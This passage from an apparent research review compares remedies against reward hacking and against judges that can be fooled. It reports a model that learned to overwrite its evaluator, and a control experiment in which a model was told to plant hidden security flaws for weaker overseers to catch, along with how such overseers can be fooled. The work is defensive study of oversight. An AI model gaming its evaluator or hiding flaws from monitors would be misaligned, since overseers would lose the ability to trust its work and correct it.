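There is little evidence on how well combining judges works against a producer in training. El Mansouri and colleagues cite earlier RLHF methods that use an ensemble of reward models to estimate uncertainty, or that lower uncertain rewards, but their own experiments test noise correction instead. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested the methods for combining correlated judges, described earlier, in reinforcement learning. Some evidence from training supports using an imperfect check to weight answers rather than exclude them. When a model's most common answer served as the answer key, weighting each vote by a tool-based check improved results for all 15 combinations of model and test,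 even though only 25% to 39% of the answers the check approved were correct. Discarding the answers that failed the same check made results worse.

Developers can also look for warning signs inside the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers who used contrasting pairs of sentences to find a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanied taking a shortcut, then reduced the advantage of answers in which the pattern was strong. For Phi-4-mini, which had learned to overwrite its evaluator, the share of attempts that gamed the evaluator fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only when the model generated answers, without changing its training, left the gaming rate at 72.3%. The method requires access to the model's internals and some idea of what the shortcut looks like, and the researchers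 tested it on one kind of exploit.

### Falling back on a default action

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) limit what a finished system does, whereas the methods above try to improve what the producer learns. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, chooses among the actions an AI agent proposes. One of these is a default, such as doing nothing, which they assume is safe.

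Several overseers score every proposed action. If q_i(a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is the default, the penalty for a is

Δ(a) = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|, summed over the overseers

The system then takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is and λ sets how cautious the system is. The overseers only have to score a harmful action differently from the default, even if they disagree on what is best. The penalty ignores the direction of the difference, so it also applies to an action that the overseers like much better than the default.

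Developers don't choose λ in advance. They choose an acceptable average rate of harm, α, and after each action the system updates

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is the harm the action caused, from 0 to 1, and η is the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, which is exactly a 5% rate. Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average harm is at most

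α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the system always choose the default. The second term disappears over time. If λ starts at 0 and λ̄ is 3, it is still 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, provided that the overseers never give another action exactly the same scores as the default.

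The main experiment used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs for each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough repair. The quickest repair was the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each repair after seeing it and four random files from the project.

| Rule for choosing a repair | Repairs with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
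|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Harm rates stayed close to or below their targets, but the overseers may have contributed little to this. A system that ignored them and chose the most thorough repair at random 17.6% of the time would also have an expected flaw rate of 9.7%, and it would solve 15.0% of the problems, compared with 15.3% with the overseers. At the 5% target, a system that ignored the overseers would solve 13.5%, compared with 14.3% with them. Most of the control seems to come from the update rule, which uses feedback after each choice on whether the repair contained a flaw. In a version with GPT-5.4 models and a 5% target, the flaw rate was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten.

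The overseers appear more useful in a text adventure game where actions can be unethical. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the average reward was 55.5, about the same as the unconstrained agent's 54.0. Random mixing with the default would have earned about 46 at that violation rate. However, rewards varied considerably between the ten runs.

Overman and Bayati also calculate how much overseer errors can distort the penalty. If overseer i's score is never wrong by more than σ_i, and σ is the sum of these limits, the penalty is within 2σ of what error-free overseers would give. The limit is 2σ because each term in the penalty compares two scores, and both can be wrong. For ten overseers, each wrong by at most 0.05, σ is 0.5, so the penalty can be off by at most 1.

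This affects how cautious the system must be. If κ is the smallest penalty that error-free overseers would give any harmful action, and B is the largest advantage in usefulness any action has over the default, then a λ of B/(κ − 2σ) is enough to prevent all harm. With B = 0.5 and κ = 1.5, this value is 0.33 for perfect overseers and 1 for those in the example. If κ is no greater than 2σ, the result gives no guarantee.

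The bound covers systematic errors and errors that all the overseers share, so it is stronger than one that assumes random noise. But σ_i must be the largest error on any action, not a typical one. If some action can completely fool ten overseers who score from 0 to 1, σ could be as high as 10, and the penalty can never exceed 10. The bound then gives no guarantee, and a harmful action that looks just like the default gets no penalty at any λ.

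The feedback has the same weakness. Random mistakes in measuring harm average out over time, but if a systematic mistake can understate harm by up to x, the long-run limit rises from α to α + x. If a judge never recognises some kind of harm, its feedback will make the system less cautious after causing that harm. Overman and Bayati also warn that a limit on the average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, where even one failure would be unacceptable.

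### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What developers must know | Errors tested | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting for error rates | How often the checker errs | Random errors, rejected formats, real checkers and reward models | A triggered answer gets the same reward as a correct one |
| Alternating with a correct checker | The truth on 10% to 50% of training steps | Planted triggers in arithmetic | The trigger usually survives, and sparse checks do not stop a collapse |
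| Hardening the judge | Outputs that fool it | Triggers found by search, with one producer and judge | A new search finds new triggers |
| Penalising an internal pattern | What the shortcut looks like inside the producer | Overwriting the evaluator | A quarter of attempts still gamed it |
| Penalising disagreement | Scores from judges with different weaknesses | Judge panels on fixed answers, but not in training | Errors that all the judges share |
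| Calibrated conservatism | A safe default, and how much harm each action caused | Planted security flaws and unethical choices in games | Harm that resembles the default, unnoticed harm and rare disasters |
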